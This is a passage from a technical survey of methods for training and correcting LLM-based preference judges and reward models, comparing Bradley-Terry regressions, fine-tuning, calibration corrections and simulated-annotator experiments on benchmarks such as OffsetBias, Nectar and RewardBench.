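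The comparison between BTL2 and SFT is even harder to interpret because, unlike SFT, BTL2 reads the responses separately, writes rationales first and leaves the language model frozen. Any of these differences could help or hurt it. Isolating the effect of the Bradley-Terry formula would require comparing two methods that differ only in whether they use it.

### How far the judges are above guessing

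A judge that always picks the same position can beat random guessing if the preferred response appears there more often. The precision and recall that Sahoo and colleagues report make it possible to estimate how uneven the positions are. Take the pairs in which the preferred response is in one given position, and call their share of the test set $\pi$. A judge with recall $R$ misses $(1-R)\pi$ of these. With precision $P$, it also wrongly chooses that position in $R\pi(1-P)/P$ of cases. Together these are all its errors, so for accuracy $a$,

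$$\pi = \frac{1-a}{(1-R) + R(1-P)/P}.$$

For BTL2 with Llama on OffsetBias, $a=0.800$, $P=0.802$ and $R=0.702$, which gives $\pi = 0.42$. The same calculation gives between 0.38 and 0.50 for the other judges whose figures allow it, with an average also of 0.42. Always choosing the other position would therefore score about 58%.

This makes some of the OffsetBias results look much weaker. BTL with Prometheus scores 60.5%, two or three points above a strategy that ignores the responses. JudgeLM scores about the same as that strategy, and both small base judges score below it when they process the responses together. BTL2 and SFT still score far above it.

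The imbalance also gives the trained judges a small advantage over the untrained ones. Training can adjust the constant in the BTL2 formula, or the weights of a fine-tuned language model, to favor the position that wins more often, but a frozen judge gets no such adjustment. Training on each pair in both orders would have removed this advantage. On Nectar, the same calculation gives a share close to one half for most judges, so the problem hardly arises there.

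The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, aren't comparable across all the judges, so accuracy is the safer measure. For BTL and the two small base judges, recall always equals accuracy, as happens when software averages recall over both positions, weighted by the number of examples in each. For BTL2 and SFT, recall differs from accuracy and seems to describe only one position.

### Why a correction can make a judge worse

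On Nectar, three of the four regressions were less accurate than the judge they were meant to correct. BTL scored 1.6 points lower than each base judge. BTL2 with Llama scored 63.5%, while Llama alone scored 64.2% when it read the responses separately and 71.0% when it read them together.

This need not contradict the argument that a regression can always fall back on the base verdict, because that argument is about the training loss and holds only with enough data. Better-calibrated probabilities can reduce a judge's loss even if it orders a few more pairs incorrectly.

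The penalty on large weights probably contributes too, because it also shrinks $v$, the weight on the base verdict. This matters more for BTL2 than for BTL, because base scores of 4 and 3 in BTL2 add only $0.29v$ to the predicted log-odds. To turn that lead into a 69% chance of winning, $v$ has to be about 2.8, and the penalty grows with the square of $v$. The regression can often reach the same log-odds with a smaller penalty by putting small weights on many of the 4,096 embedding features. In BTL, the base judge gives its verdict after writing a rationale that often already determines the verdict, so the base log-odds can be large and a small $v$ is enough.

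One of their experiments supports this explanation, although Sahoo and colleagues ran it for a different purpose. They wanted to know how much the quality of the embedding matters, so they deleted a random share of its features and fitted the judges again. These are the accuracies with Prometheus:

| Features deleted | BTL2, OffsetBias | BTL2, Nectar | BTL, Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 72.4 | 71.2 |
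| 50% | 74.3 | 62.3 | 68.4 |
| 75% | 61.6 | 61.6 | 70.7 |
| 87.5% | 57.4 | 56.9 | 67.9 |
| Base judge alone | 64.8 | 62.5 | 70.7 |

As the embedding got worse, BTL2's accuracy fell well below the base judge's on both datasets. It should have levelled off near the base judge's accuracy if BTL2 could fall back on the base verdict. With 87.5% of the features deleted, BTL2's F1 score on OffsetBias was 0.006, so it was choosing the same position almost every time. Its accuracy of 57.4% also fits the estimate of about 58% for always choosing one position. BTL stayed much closer to its base judge on Nectar, as expected from the difference in scale. These interpretations assume that the random deletions spared the base judge's score, and each figure comes from a single run.

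Across both datasets and both base judges, all eight single runs with no deleted features are more accurate than the corresponding 10-run averages, by between 1.3 and 10.7 points. Luck with the training sample is unlikely to explain all eight differences, so the set-up probably differed, perhaps in the amount of training data. In these runs every regression beat its base judge on Nectar, though by only 0.5 points in the closest case, so falling below the base judge is avoidable.

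Sahoo and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty. Accuracy fell when the penalty was very weak or very strong, and in one rating task a strong penalty made the regression's error larger than the base judge's. Cross-validation can find a good strength, but it can't change the values the penalty pulls the weights towards.

### Does the regression need fewer labels?

Sahoo and colleagues trained the judges on different amounts of data, starting at 1% of the training pairs. On OffsetBias, BTL2 was more accurate than SFT up to about 10% of the data, or 680 pairs, and SFT was more accurate with plenty of data. On Nectar, SFT was more accurate than both regressions at every amount tested.

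The paper attributes the OffsetBias result to the number of parameters, because a small regression learns quickly but soon stops improving, while a model with billions of weights can keep using new data. But the kind of label mattered more than the number of labels. If parameter count fully explained the result, BTL2 should also have led on Nectar when labels were scarce, but SFT was already ahead at 1% of the data. The Nectar judges had 839 pairs at that point, not many more than the 680 with which BTL2 was competitive on OffsetBias.

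They also report that their best judges outperform the best base judges with 1% of the data. This is impressive for OffsetBias, where 1% is only 68 pairs. The claim is hard to believe for Llama on Nectar, because BTL2 with 8,390 pairs was still 7.5 points behind the better way of using the base judge.

### Training time and running cost

Fitting BTL2 on OffsetBias took 2.8 minutes on one GPU, mostly to compute embeddings, while SFT took 19.3 minutes. On Nectar, BTL2 took 36 minutes and SFT took 277. SFT therefore took 6.9 and 7.7 times as long as BTL2, less than the order of magnitude that Sahoo and colleagues describe. The ratios for BTL, which needs only one rationale per pair, are closer to that, at about 9.5 and 12.

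These times may not include writing the rationales. According to the paper's inference figures, the base judge takes about 2.4 minutes to write them for 680 pairs. Adding that brings the total to 5.2 minutes, which is still about a quarter of the time SFT takes.

BTL2 also has to write two rationales for every new pair. It uses about 278 GPU seconds per 1,000 pairs, including 209 on writing them. A fine-tuned judge that outputs only a label can skip the rationales. BTL2 saves 16.5 minutes in training, which is about as long as it takes to judge 3,600 pairs, so SFT might use less GPU time overall for a developer with far more pairs to judge.

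### Results on human ratings

The human labels in the same paper are ratings of single responses. Sahoo and colleagues predicted these ratings with a least-squares regression that combines the embedding of a rationale with the base judge's score, much as BTL2 does for each response. They trained it on 859 human ratings of summaries from the Summarize from Feedback dataset and on 2,030 ratings of chatbot answers from HelpSteer2.

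The regression had the lowest squared error of all the judges in every test. On the summaries with Prometheus, for instance, the error fell from 6.35 for the base judge to 2.63, compared with 3.62 for SFT. A preference judge, however, needs to put responses in the right order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this, with 1 for a perfect match to the human order and 0 for no relation:

| Judge | Summaries, Prometheus | Summaries, Llama | HelpSteer2, Prometheus | HelpSteer2, Llama |
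|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base judge | 0.315 | 0.212 | 0.152 | 0.186 |
| Least-squares regression | 0.292 | 0.176 | 0.244 | 0.243 |
| SFT | 0.330 | 0.211 | 0.300 | 0.153 |

SFT beats the regression by this measure in three of four cases, and on the summaries the regression orders responses slightly worse than the untrained judge does. A regression trained on preferences might do better, because squared error doesn't directly reward correct ordering. But these are the only results in the paper based on human judgment, and they give little reason to think that a small regression orders responses better than fine-tuning does.

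### TRACT as a stronger baseline

The SFT baseline may also be weaker than it needs to be, at least for ratings, because ordinary fine-tuning treats every wrong score alike. Suppose the correct score is 1 and a judge gives it a probability of 0.6. The cross-entropy loss is 0.51 whether the remaining 0.4 goes to a score of 2 or 5, though 5 is a much worse mistake.

*TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) adds a loss that accounts for how far the wrong scores are from the correct one. The loss is the squared difference between the correct score and the average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities. In the example, the correct score is 1 and the judge gives it a probability of 0.6. If the remaining probability goes to 2, the average is 1.4 and the squared error is 0.16. If it goes to 5, the average is 2.6 and the squared error is 2.56.

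TRACT also trains the judge to write a rationale before its score, in two stages. It first trains the judge on rationales by GPT-4, then has it write its own for the same examples. In the second stage, it trains a fresh copy of the original model on the judge's own rationales, so that the training rationales resemble the ones the judge will write in use. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the average correlation with the reference scores on four test sets was 0.650, compared with 0.557 for ordinary fine-tuning on rationales and 0.591 for Prometheus. Without the second stage, the average was 0.556.

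The journal version of *Quantitative LLM Judges*, from August 2026, uses TRACT as its fine-tuning baseline and describes its judges in the abstract as "competitive with" TRACT. In the 2025 abstract, Sahoo and colleagues made a stronger claim, that the regressions can be more statistically efficient than supervised fine-tuning when human feedback is limited. In the newer abstract, they say only that the method doesn't require fine-tuning and can be used with limited feedback, which is easier to defend given the results on Nectar.

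TRACT's results don't show which approach needs fewer labels. Chiang and colleagues trained it on about 100,000 examples, all generated by GPT-4, including the scores. TRACT also learns from ratings of single responses, so it is more natural to compare it with the least-squares regression than with BTL2.

### Correcting a judge with three numbers

Small corrections have also been tested on human votes. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, introduce a method called Bridge, which can work with as few as 20. It assumes that people and the judge respond to the same underlying gap in quality between two responses, but that the judge distorts it:

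$$\Delta_{\text{judge}} = \beta\,\Delta_{\text{human}} + \gamma\cdot X.$$

Here $\beta$ scales the gap, and $X$ contains measurable differences between the responses, such as length. Two thresholds turn the human gap into probabilities for a win, a tie and a loss, as in ordinal regression.

To fit the model, a developer first obtains the judge's probability for each verdict, either from the output layer or by sampling many verdicts and counting them. The developer then converts those probabilities into the judge's gap and fits $\beta$, $\gamma$ and the human thresholds to the votes. When labels are few, Maia Polo and colleagues set $\gamma$ to zero, which leaves three parameters to learn.

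Suppose the judge's gap in favour of A is 2 and its thresholds are at $-0.5$ and $0.5$. It then gives A an 82% chance of winning. If the fitted $\beta$ is 2 and people have the same thresholds, the human gap is 1. The corrected chances are 62% for A, 20% for a tie and 18% for B, so A is still the most likely outcome, but the judge was overconfident.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on 5,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, with six judges and 20 to 320 human votes for training. On average, the corrected judges had lower loss, better calibration and higher accuracy than the raw ones. A plain logistic regression on the judge's probabilities also beat the raw judges. Bridge outperformed this regression most clearly on a different dataset, which contains ratings of single responses.

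Because a tie counts as a possible answer, accuracy can rise without any change in how the judge orders the pairs. With only three numbers and a positive $\beta$, Bridge keeps the judge's ordering from "most clearly A" to "most clearly B". It can move the points at which the verdict changes, for instance to predict more ties or to offset a bias towards one position, but it can't identify which particular pairs the judge has misread.

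Reordering requires more information, which Bridge can include through $X$. Maia Polo and colleagues started with 47 features and looked for those that people and judges weigh differently. On Chatbot Arena, people gave more weight to length and creativity than all six judges did, while the judges gave more weight to bold text. The length result is surprising because researchers often say that judges favour long answers. Adding such features sometimes improved the predictions, but most of the improvement came from the three-number version.

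They also considered using embeddings as features, as BTL2 does, but saw no clear advantage for now. Yet BTL2's gain on OffsetBias comes almost entirely from its embedding. Adding an embedding means fitting thousands more weights, which may be worthwhile when the base judge makes systematic errors that show up in its rationales, but a drawback otherwise.

### SAJA and the choice of classifier

SAJA uses an intermediate number of inputs, 14 per pair. Kola and colleagues have GPT-4.1 score each response from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, such as helpfulness, accuracy and coherence. A small classifier then predicts the human preference from these scores. The paper also tests a finer rubric that splits the qualities into more specific criteria.

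On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbots' answers, accuracy rose from 78% for the raw judge to 86%. This is a larger gain than most in this area, but it depends heavily on the choice of classifier. The table shows their accuracy in percent:

| Method | Broad rubric | Finer rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | 78 | 78 |
| Logistic regression on the difference in overall score | 78 | 78 |
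| Logistic regression on all scores | 75 | 69 |
| Linear support vector machine | 76 | 86 |
| Nonlinear support vector machine | 65 | 72 |
| Random forest | 74 | 75 |
| Boosted decision trees | 61 | 80 |
| Small neural network | 62 | 62 |

Only two of the 12 classifiers that use all the scores beat the raw judge, and the 86% is the best of the 12. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine both draw a straight boundary through the same features, so the 17-point gap between them on the finer rubric suggests the result is unstable. Kola and colleagues kept all pairs from the same question together in either the training or the test set. This is good practice, but MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so the test set covers about 16.

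The regression on the difference in overall score has one weight and one constant, and if the constant is zero it is a Bradley-Terry judge. As expected, it is no more accurate than the raw judge, but its area under the curve (AUC) is 0.88, compared with 0.82 for the support vector machine with 86% accuracy. AUC is the probability that a judge gives A a higher chance of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that A lost.

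The linear classifiers were also not constrained to treat the two responses alike. When Kola and colleagues ranked the 14 scores by the size of their weights, the coherence of response B came first and the coherence of response A came last. An antisymmetric classifier would give these two scores equal and opposite weights. Using the seven differences between A's and B's scores as inputs would enforce this and halve the number of weights, which seems worth trying with so little data.

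### How many labels a correction needs

Kola and colleagues say that SAJA typically requires 100 to 500 human labels, and that a few hundred recover most of the benefit. This holds for their ratings of summaries, where a fifth of the training data gave a correlation of 0.78 with human scores and all of it gave 0.81. On MT-Bench, however, a fifth of the training data (at most about 420 pairs) gave an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Half the data gave 0.75, and all of it gave 0.82.

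In other work on correcting ratings, the best method also depended on the number of labels. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares a linear correction with a flexible neural one. With 100 labels, the linear correction matched the overall distribution of human scores better and was about as accurate on individual items. With 1,500, the neural correction did better on every metric. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) reports significant improvements across 29 tasks from a simple correction fitted to a small labelled set.

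Even simple corrections seem to need a minimum number of human-scored items. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), straight-line corrections fitted to fewer than about 40 items were unreliable, with a 95% interval that included zero. Putting the same items in the judge's prompt as examples worked better. But Maia Polo and colleagues found that examples in the prompt did worse than a fitted correction, so the better choice probably depends on the judge and the task.

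A developer can also get more out of each label by collecting more verdicts from the judge. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* collects several verdicts on the same pair and uses a small labelled set to learn which label each pattern of votes predicts. The fitted correction can reflect that a 6–4 split often goes with a tie, whereas a majority vote treats it the same as a 10–0 split.

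The number of weights is a poor predictor of how many labels a correction needs. BTL2 has about 4,100 weights and reportedly beat its base judges on OffsetBias with 68 pairs, while SAJA's classifiers had far fewer inputs and still did poorly on MT-Bench with around 400. The planted errors in OffsetBias may affect the rationales strongly and consistently, and human preferences between ordinary chatbot answers are unlikely to be so uniform.

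## Experiments with simulated annotators

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) isolated the effect of the Bradley-Terry formula by comparing two judges that differed only in their training loss. One was a Bradley-Terry judge, and the other was a win/loss classifier, which reads one response at a time and predicts whether it won. Both used the same small network on the same frozen embeddings. An existing reward model stood in for the human annotator, so the team could choose how many labels there were and how many of them were wrong. The classifier did better when many labels were wrong, and the Bradley-Terry judge did better when few were.

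### How the simulation works

The prompts came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, which each have about 42,000 training prompts and 2,300 test prompts. Six language models generated the responses: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B, and a version of each that the team had fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers. Each model generated 10 responses to every training prompt and 500 to every test prompt.

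The reward model that replaced the annotator, called the gold model, gives each response a score $r$, which the simulation treats as its true quality. The better response of a pair gets the "preferred" label with probability

$$\sigma(\beta\,|r_A - r_B|),$$

where $\beta$ is the annotator's skill. If two responses are 0.8 apart, the label is correct 60% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$, 69% at $\beta = 1$ and 92% at $\beta = 3$. Most of the wrong labels therefore fall on close pairs, as one would expect with people. Over all pairs, the six skill levels gave these error rates:

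| Skill $\beta$ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, Harmless | 37% | 33% | 28% | 14% | 9% | 5% |
| Wrong labels, Helpful | 38% | 34% | 30% | 14% | 9% | 5% |

Sun and colleagues trained three judges on embeddings from Gemma 2B. Two were networks with the same layers, one trained with the Bradley-Terry loss and the other as a win/loss classifier. The third was a win/loss classifier made of boosted decision trees. Sun and colleagues did not train a Bradley-Terry version of the trees because, they argue, the loss requires a network that processes both responses. This claim is too strict, since ranking software for search engines has long trained boosted trees on pairs. The comparison between the two networks is fairer than the comparisons with the trees.

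Each judge picked the best of the 500 responses to each test prompt and was evaluated by the gold model's score for that pick. This measures how useful a judge is for selecting responses, which can be very different from its pairwise accuracy. A judge that ranks the ten best responses correctly at the top and orders the other 490 at random always picks the best response, but its pairwise accuracy is only 52%. Conversely, a judge that ranks the worst response first and makes no other mistake always picks the worst response, despite a pairwise accuracy of 99.6%.

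The study is large because each run needs little compute. It covers every combination of six language models, two datasets, three ways of choosing pairs, six noise levels, three judges and four dataset sizes. That makes 2,592 settings, each run with five random seeds, for a total of 12,960 runs. A single machine with 128 processor cores could repeat them all in about 50 hours.

### Which judge copes better with wrong labels

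In the default setting of 40,000 labels and $\beta = 1$, where nearly 30% of labels were wrong, the win/loss classifiers generally picked better responses than the Bradley-Terry judge.

As the simulated annotators made more errors, the classifiers lost less quality than the Bradley-Terry judge. The classifiers generally did better when about 30% or more of the labels were wrong. The Bradley-Terry judge did better when fewer than 10% were wrong, and the paper's appendix describes it as better or equal below 15%. No setting had an error rate between 14% and 28%, so the classifiers could start to do better anywhere in that range.

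The paper presents these results as charts and describes which judge did better, but not by how much. The charts extend to 1.75 points of gold score for Harmless and 9 for Helpful, but the two scales aren't comparable because they come from different gold models.

The team also varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000. The classifiers outperformed the Bradley-Terry judges at every size and improved more steadily as labels were added. This comparison does not show that classifiers need less data in general, because it kept $\beta$ at 1, a noise level at which they were already ahead. Their advantage may not hold for cleaner labels.

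An earlier version of the paper also includes tests on prompts from HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, where Sun and colleagues again found that the classifiers generally did better. These tests reused the gold model from the Helpful experiments, so they show that the result holds for other prompts but leave open whether it holds for other annotators.

These experiments cover only random errors. A real annotator who likes a confident tone makes the same mistake repeatedly, and either judge would learn that mistake. The results also provide little evidence about direct classifiers that read both responses together, because both methods in this study score each response separately and differ only in how they learn the score.

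### Why noise might favour the classifier

The simulated preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so violations of the model can't explain the classifiers' lead. The log-odds that A beats B are $\beta(r_A - r_B)$, so a Bradley-Terry model with scores $\beta r$ fits at every noise level, and more noise only shrinks the scores. There are no cycles, and a response's appeal doesn't depend on what it is compared with. If anything, the set-up should favour the Bradley-Terry judge.

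Sun and colleagues suggest that the classifier has an easier target. It estimates a response's average win rate, which varies less than its probability of beating a particular opponent. They describe this objective as less noisy.

The variance is indeed lower, but that doesn't mean there is less noise. Suppose half of all responses have a true score of 1 and the other half $-1$, and opponents are random. Code a win as 1 and a loss as 0, so that the labels have a total variance of 0.25. At $\beta = 1$, the Bradley-Terry target accounts for 0.073 of this and the win/loss target for 0.036. Whatever the target doesn't account for is noise, so the classifier has more of it:

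| Skill $\beta$ | Noise left, Bradley-Terry | Noise left, win/loss | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.237 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 50% |

Ignoring the opponent hurts predictions a lot when labels are clean but very little when they are noisy. This is consistent with the Bradley-Terry judge's lead at low error rates and explains why that lead disappears as errors increase, but it doesn't explain why the classifier overtakes the judge.

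Training may explain the rest. Both networks used one fixed learning rate and one stopping rule, and the team says that tuning these would very likely improve performance. With these settings, the Bradley-Terry network might overfit wrong labels more than the classifier does. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect support for this. It averaged the predictions of ten judges trained on simulated labels, which reduces the effects of overfitting, and the averaging helped most when labels were noisy. A better-tuned Bradley-Terry judge might therefore close some of the gap.

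### Comparing responses to different prompts

Annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues also tried pairs drawn at random from the whole dataset, so the gold model might compare an answer about taxes with a poem. With 40,000 labels and $\beta = 1$, training on these cross-prompt pairs gave clearly better judges than training on same-prompt pairs, for both the Bradley-Terry judge and the win/loss classifiers.

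Sun and colleagues explain this with the theoretical result described earlier, that wider gaps in quality between prompts lead to fewer wrong labels. For normally distributed scores, the share of correct labels depends only on the product of the annotator's skill and the spread of the scores. They calculate that about 67.5% of labels are correct when this product is 1.

The share should be 72.5%, because they define "spread" as the standard deviation of single scores, and the gap between two scores has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. The figure given would be right if "spread" meant the standard deviation of the gap.

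Suppose that average quality varies as much between prompts as the quality of individual responses varies within a prompt. The variance of the gap doubles for cross-prompt pairs, and the share of correct labels rises from 72.5% to 77.8%.

Fewer errors are probably only part of the reason. Some of the additional correct labels only reflect that one prompt tends to get better answers than another, which doesn't help a judge choose among 500 responses to a single prompt.

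Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give a fuller account of what makes a pair worth labelling. They use Fisher information, a standard measure of how much data reveal about a model's weights. For a Bradley-Terry judge whose score is a weighted sum of features, it is

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} p(1-p)\,(\phi_A-\phi_B)(\phi_A-\phi_B)^\top,$$

where $p$ is the probability that A wins and $\phi$ is the vector of features. A pair is informative if the two responses have very different features and the outcome is still uncertain. These two aims conflict when the difference in features also makes the winner obvious. With a single feature of weight 1, a pair contributes 0.14 if the gap in score is 0.8, 0.44 if it is 2.4, and 0.17 if it is 5. The maximum is at about 2.4, where 92% of labels favour the better response.

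Comparing responses that are moderately far apart works best, at least in this simple case. Pairing responses to different prompts can help by widening gaps that are too small and by making the features more varied. Shen and colleagues tested eight ways of choosing pairs for a Bradley-Terry judge and found that allowing these cross-prompt pairs made labelling significantly more efficient.

If small gaps are the problem, cross-prompt pairs should help most when the responses to each prompt are similar. Sun and colleagues tested this by using the gold model to choose the same-prompt pairs. When they paired the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, training on same-prompt pairs often failed to produce a useful judge, and cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal. Cross-prompt pairs helped little, but did no evident harm, when the same-prompt pairs matched the best response with the worst.

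They add that randomly chosen pairs have average gaps similar to those of the middle-ranked pairs, and conclude that developers usually face the first situation. The similarity is surprising. If scores were normally distributed, the average gap would be 1.13 standard deviations between two random responses, 0.25 between the middle two of ten, and 3.08 between the best and worst. The gap for random pairs would therefore be closer to the middle gap than to the largest one, but still much larger than the middle gap.

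The larger doubt is still whether people could provide such labels. The gold model can compare a tax answer with a poem because it scores every response on a single scale. Even that scale may be partly arbitrary if the model's developers trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on same-prompt pairs.

### Larger judges and more labels

Results from small networks on frozen embeddings may not carry over to fully fine-tuned judges. *Reusing Embeddings* compares the two kinds of judge on the same Helpful and Harmless prompts, with 500 to 10,000 simulated labels. The small judges consistently beat a fine-tuned GPT-2, an early and much weaker language model. They matched a fine-tuned Gemma 2B on Harmless but did worse on Helpful, where the larger judge gained more from additional and cleaner labels. When labels were few or very noisy, the small judges did as well or better. Training on 10,000 pairs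 took 28 seconds on a CPU for a small network and 79 minutes on a GPU for Gemma 2B.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used much more data in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They trained Bradley-Terry judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 pairs labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. When the judge's data limited the improvement in gold score, rather than how hard the developer optimised against the judge, the improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. This pattern also held with noisy labels.

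That is very slow growth. If the improvement were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ for $M$ labels, going from 5,000 to 40,000 labels would increase it by only about 12%. A training method that achieved a 12% larger improvement from the same 5,000 labels would therefore match the effect of using eight times as many labels, so a small lead for one loss over another could save a lot of annotation. Aouad and colleagues trained no win/loss classifiers, so their experiments don't show whether the lead that Sun, Shen and Ton found persists in larger judges.

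## Experiments that fine-tune whole language models on the same preferences

Researchers fine-tune whole language models to see effects that small networks on frozen embeddings can't show. They start several judges from the same model, train them on the same preference pairs and vary only the form of the judge. On new pairs from the training source, Bradley-Terry judges do at least as well as direct classifiers. On pairs from other sources, the two can differ by several points, but neither is always better.

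### Three judges trained on the same pairs

In 2024, Mahan and colleagues compared a Bradley-Terry judge with two direct classifiers: PairRM, which has a classification layer, and GenRM, which outputs a letter. They started each judge from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which is now far behind the best language models, and trained it on 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a GPT model's ratings. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, all three scored about 73 to 74%. All three used the same learning rate, so tuning it separately for each judge might have revealed a difference.

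The untrained Llama picked the preferred response in only 52% of these pairs when it answered immediately. It reached 68% when it wrote a rationale before answering and the final choice was a majority vote over 32 attempts. A direct classifier of this size therefore benefits little from the model's existing ability to compare responses, at least when it answers without a rationale.

Mahan and colleagues also tested the judges on RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,985 pairs in four categories. Chat covers ordinary conversation, Chat-Hard covers trick questions and subtle differences, Safety covers when to refuse a request, and Reasoning covers correct and incorrect mathematics and code. The overall score is usually the average of the four. For a judge that is right 80% of the time, the standard error on this many pairs is

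$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{2985}} = 0.0073,$$

or about 0.7 percentage points. At 93% accuracy it is about 0.5 points.

GenRM scored 78.9% on RewardBench and beat both the Bradley-Terry judge and PairRM, although the three had tied on UltraFeedback.

### Training on the judge's own rationales

Mahan and colleagues also trained judges to write a rationale before the verdict. Preference pairs usually come without rationales, so the researchers adapted the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), in which the model generates its own training text. The judge wrote a rationale and a verdict for each training pair, and the researchers checked the verdict against the label. They did this in three rounds, each with a new third of the data and the latest version of the judge.

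The simplest variant, STaR-SFT, trains the judge to reproduce the rationales that led to correct verdicts. It scored 67.4% on UltraFeedback, no better than the untrained model. One likely reason is that a random guess between two verdicts is right half the time, so many poor rationales end up in the training data. The training data also contains only text that the judge was already likely to generate.

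STaR-DPO learns from the failures too. It pairs an evaluation that reached the right verdict, $e^+$, with one that reached the wrong verdict, $e^-$, and minimises the DPO loss

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{P(e^+)}{P_0(e^+)}-\beta\log\frac{P(e^-)}{P_0(e^-)}\right).$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the judge in training gives to an evaluation, $P_0$ is the probability from a fixed reference copy, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The formula is a Bradley-Terry loss that compares two evaluations instead of two responses. The score of an evaluation measures how much more likely training has made it. With $\beta=1$, if training has raised the log-probability of the right evaluation by 0.5 and lowered that of the wrong one by 0.3, their scores differ by 0.8 and the loss is 0.37.

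STaR-DPO reached 73.9% on UltraFeedback, level with the judges that write no rationale. On RewardBench it scored 81.9%, three points above GenRM. Most of that lead comes from the Safety category, where STaR-DPO scored 91.0% and none of the three judges without rationales scored above 81.8%. GenRM did about as well as STaR-DPO in the other categories.

The lead also depends on voting. In the round-by-round results, the final STaR-DPO judge scored 82.6% on RewardBench with a majority vote over 32 rationales but 79.2% with one. With a single rationale, it is about as accurate as GenRM, which outputs only a letter.

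In another variant, a model sees the correct answer and writes a rationale to justify it, and the judge trains on these rationales. After three rounds this judge scored 73.2% on UltraFeedback, but its RewardBench accuracy had dropped from 75.8% to 69.5%, well below the untrained model. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the rationales differ too much from what the judge would write without the answer. Rationales from GPT-4 caused a similar problem. A judge trained on them scored 62.9% on UltraFeedback after the first round and 71.7% after two more rounds on its own rationales. The second stage of TRACT, which retrains a judge on its own rationales, addresses the same mismatch.

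The judges differed much more after training on UltraInteract, a narrower dataset of reasoning about mathematics, code and logic:

| Judge | Held-out UltraInteract pairs | RewardBench, Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with rationales | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Bradley-Terry | about 94% | below 50% |
| PairRM | about 94% | below 70.8% |
| GenRM | about 94% | 70.8% |
| STaR-DPO | 90.2% | 87.2% |

The three judges without rationales were the most accurate on UltraInteract, but all three did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench's reasoning problems. The Bradley-Terry judge's accuracy there was below 50%, which means that the features it had learned to associate with correct UltraInteract solutions were more common in the incorrect RewardBench ones. STaR-DPO scored about four points lower on UltraInteract, but 16 points higher than GenRM in RewardBench's Reasoning category. In the other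 three categories it scored 75.0%, slightly below the untrained model's 78.0%.

### Which design transfers better to new data

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, also found that direct classifiers transfer better. They trained both designs on the same sets of 40,000 and 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a public collection. The Bradley-Terry judge was more accurate on 1,000 held-out pairs from that collection, but the direct classifier was more accurate on RewardBench. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, their improved judge beat a plain Bradley-Terry judge by 11.0 points on RewardBench and a plain direct classifier by 5.1, so the plain classifier led the plain Bradley-Terry judge by 5.9 points, far more than sampling error could explain.

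They attribute this result to overfitting. The Bradley-Terry loss gives a strong training signal, and a capable language model can quickly learn to score responses in a way that works only for the training source. A direct classifier has to handle instructions and two responses in one text. They argue that this harder task pushes it to learn something more general.

Wang, Gan and colleagues' improved judge, GRAM, is a direct classifier that is first trained to generate pairs of responses, without preference labels. The second stage uses label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the labelled answer to 0.9 instead of 1. The researchers describe the resulting loss as a regularised Bradley-Terry loss, though GRAM still takes both responses as input together.

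In an experiment with human labels, by contrast, the Bradley-Terry judge did better overall. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, by a different team (Wang and colleagues), fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 6,766 pairs. An ordinary Bradley-Terry judge scored 91.5% on RewardBench, and a direct classifier that outputs only its verdict scored 90.0%. Without this fine-tuning, the model scored 84.0%. The Bradley-Terry judge's lead came from the Reasoning category, where it scored 97.9% against 90.9%. The direct classifier did better on Safety, with 93.1% against 90.5%.

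Wang and colleagues think the direct classifier has a harder job, because it must assess two responses and then compare them, while a Bradley-Terry judge assesses one at a time. One team thinks this difficulty improves generalisation, while the other thinks it lowers accuracy. Both could be right. Training on a few thousand pairs may change a large model too little for overfitting to matter, so the judge with the easier task is more accurate. With hundreds of thousands of pairs from one source, overfitting could matter more than the difficulty of the task. But the experiments also differ in model size and in who labelled the data. Wang, Gan and colleagues varied the number of pairs, but only between 40,000 and 400,000, so their results don't show what happens with a few thousand.

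*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) compares judges at 27 billion parameters. On tasks with checkable answers, a Bradley-Terry judge and a PairRM-style classifier both beat every judge that writes out its evaluation. The two did poorly on different benchmarks elsewhere, so this comparison doesn't settle which is better either.

### A judge that can represent cycles

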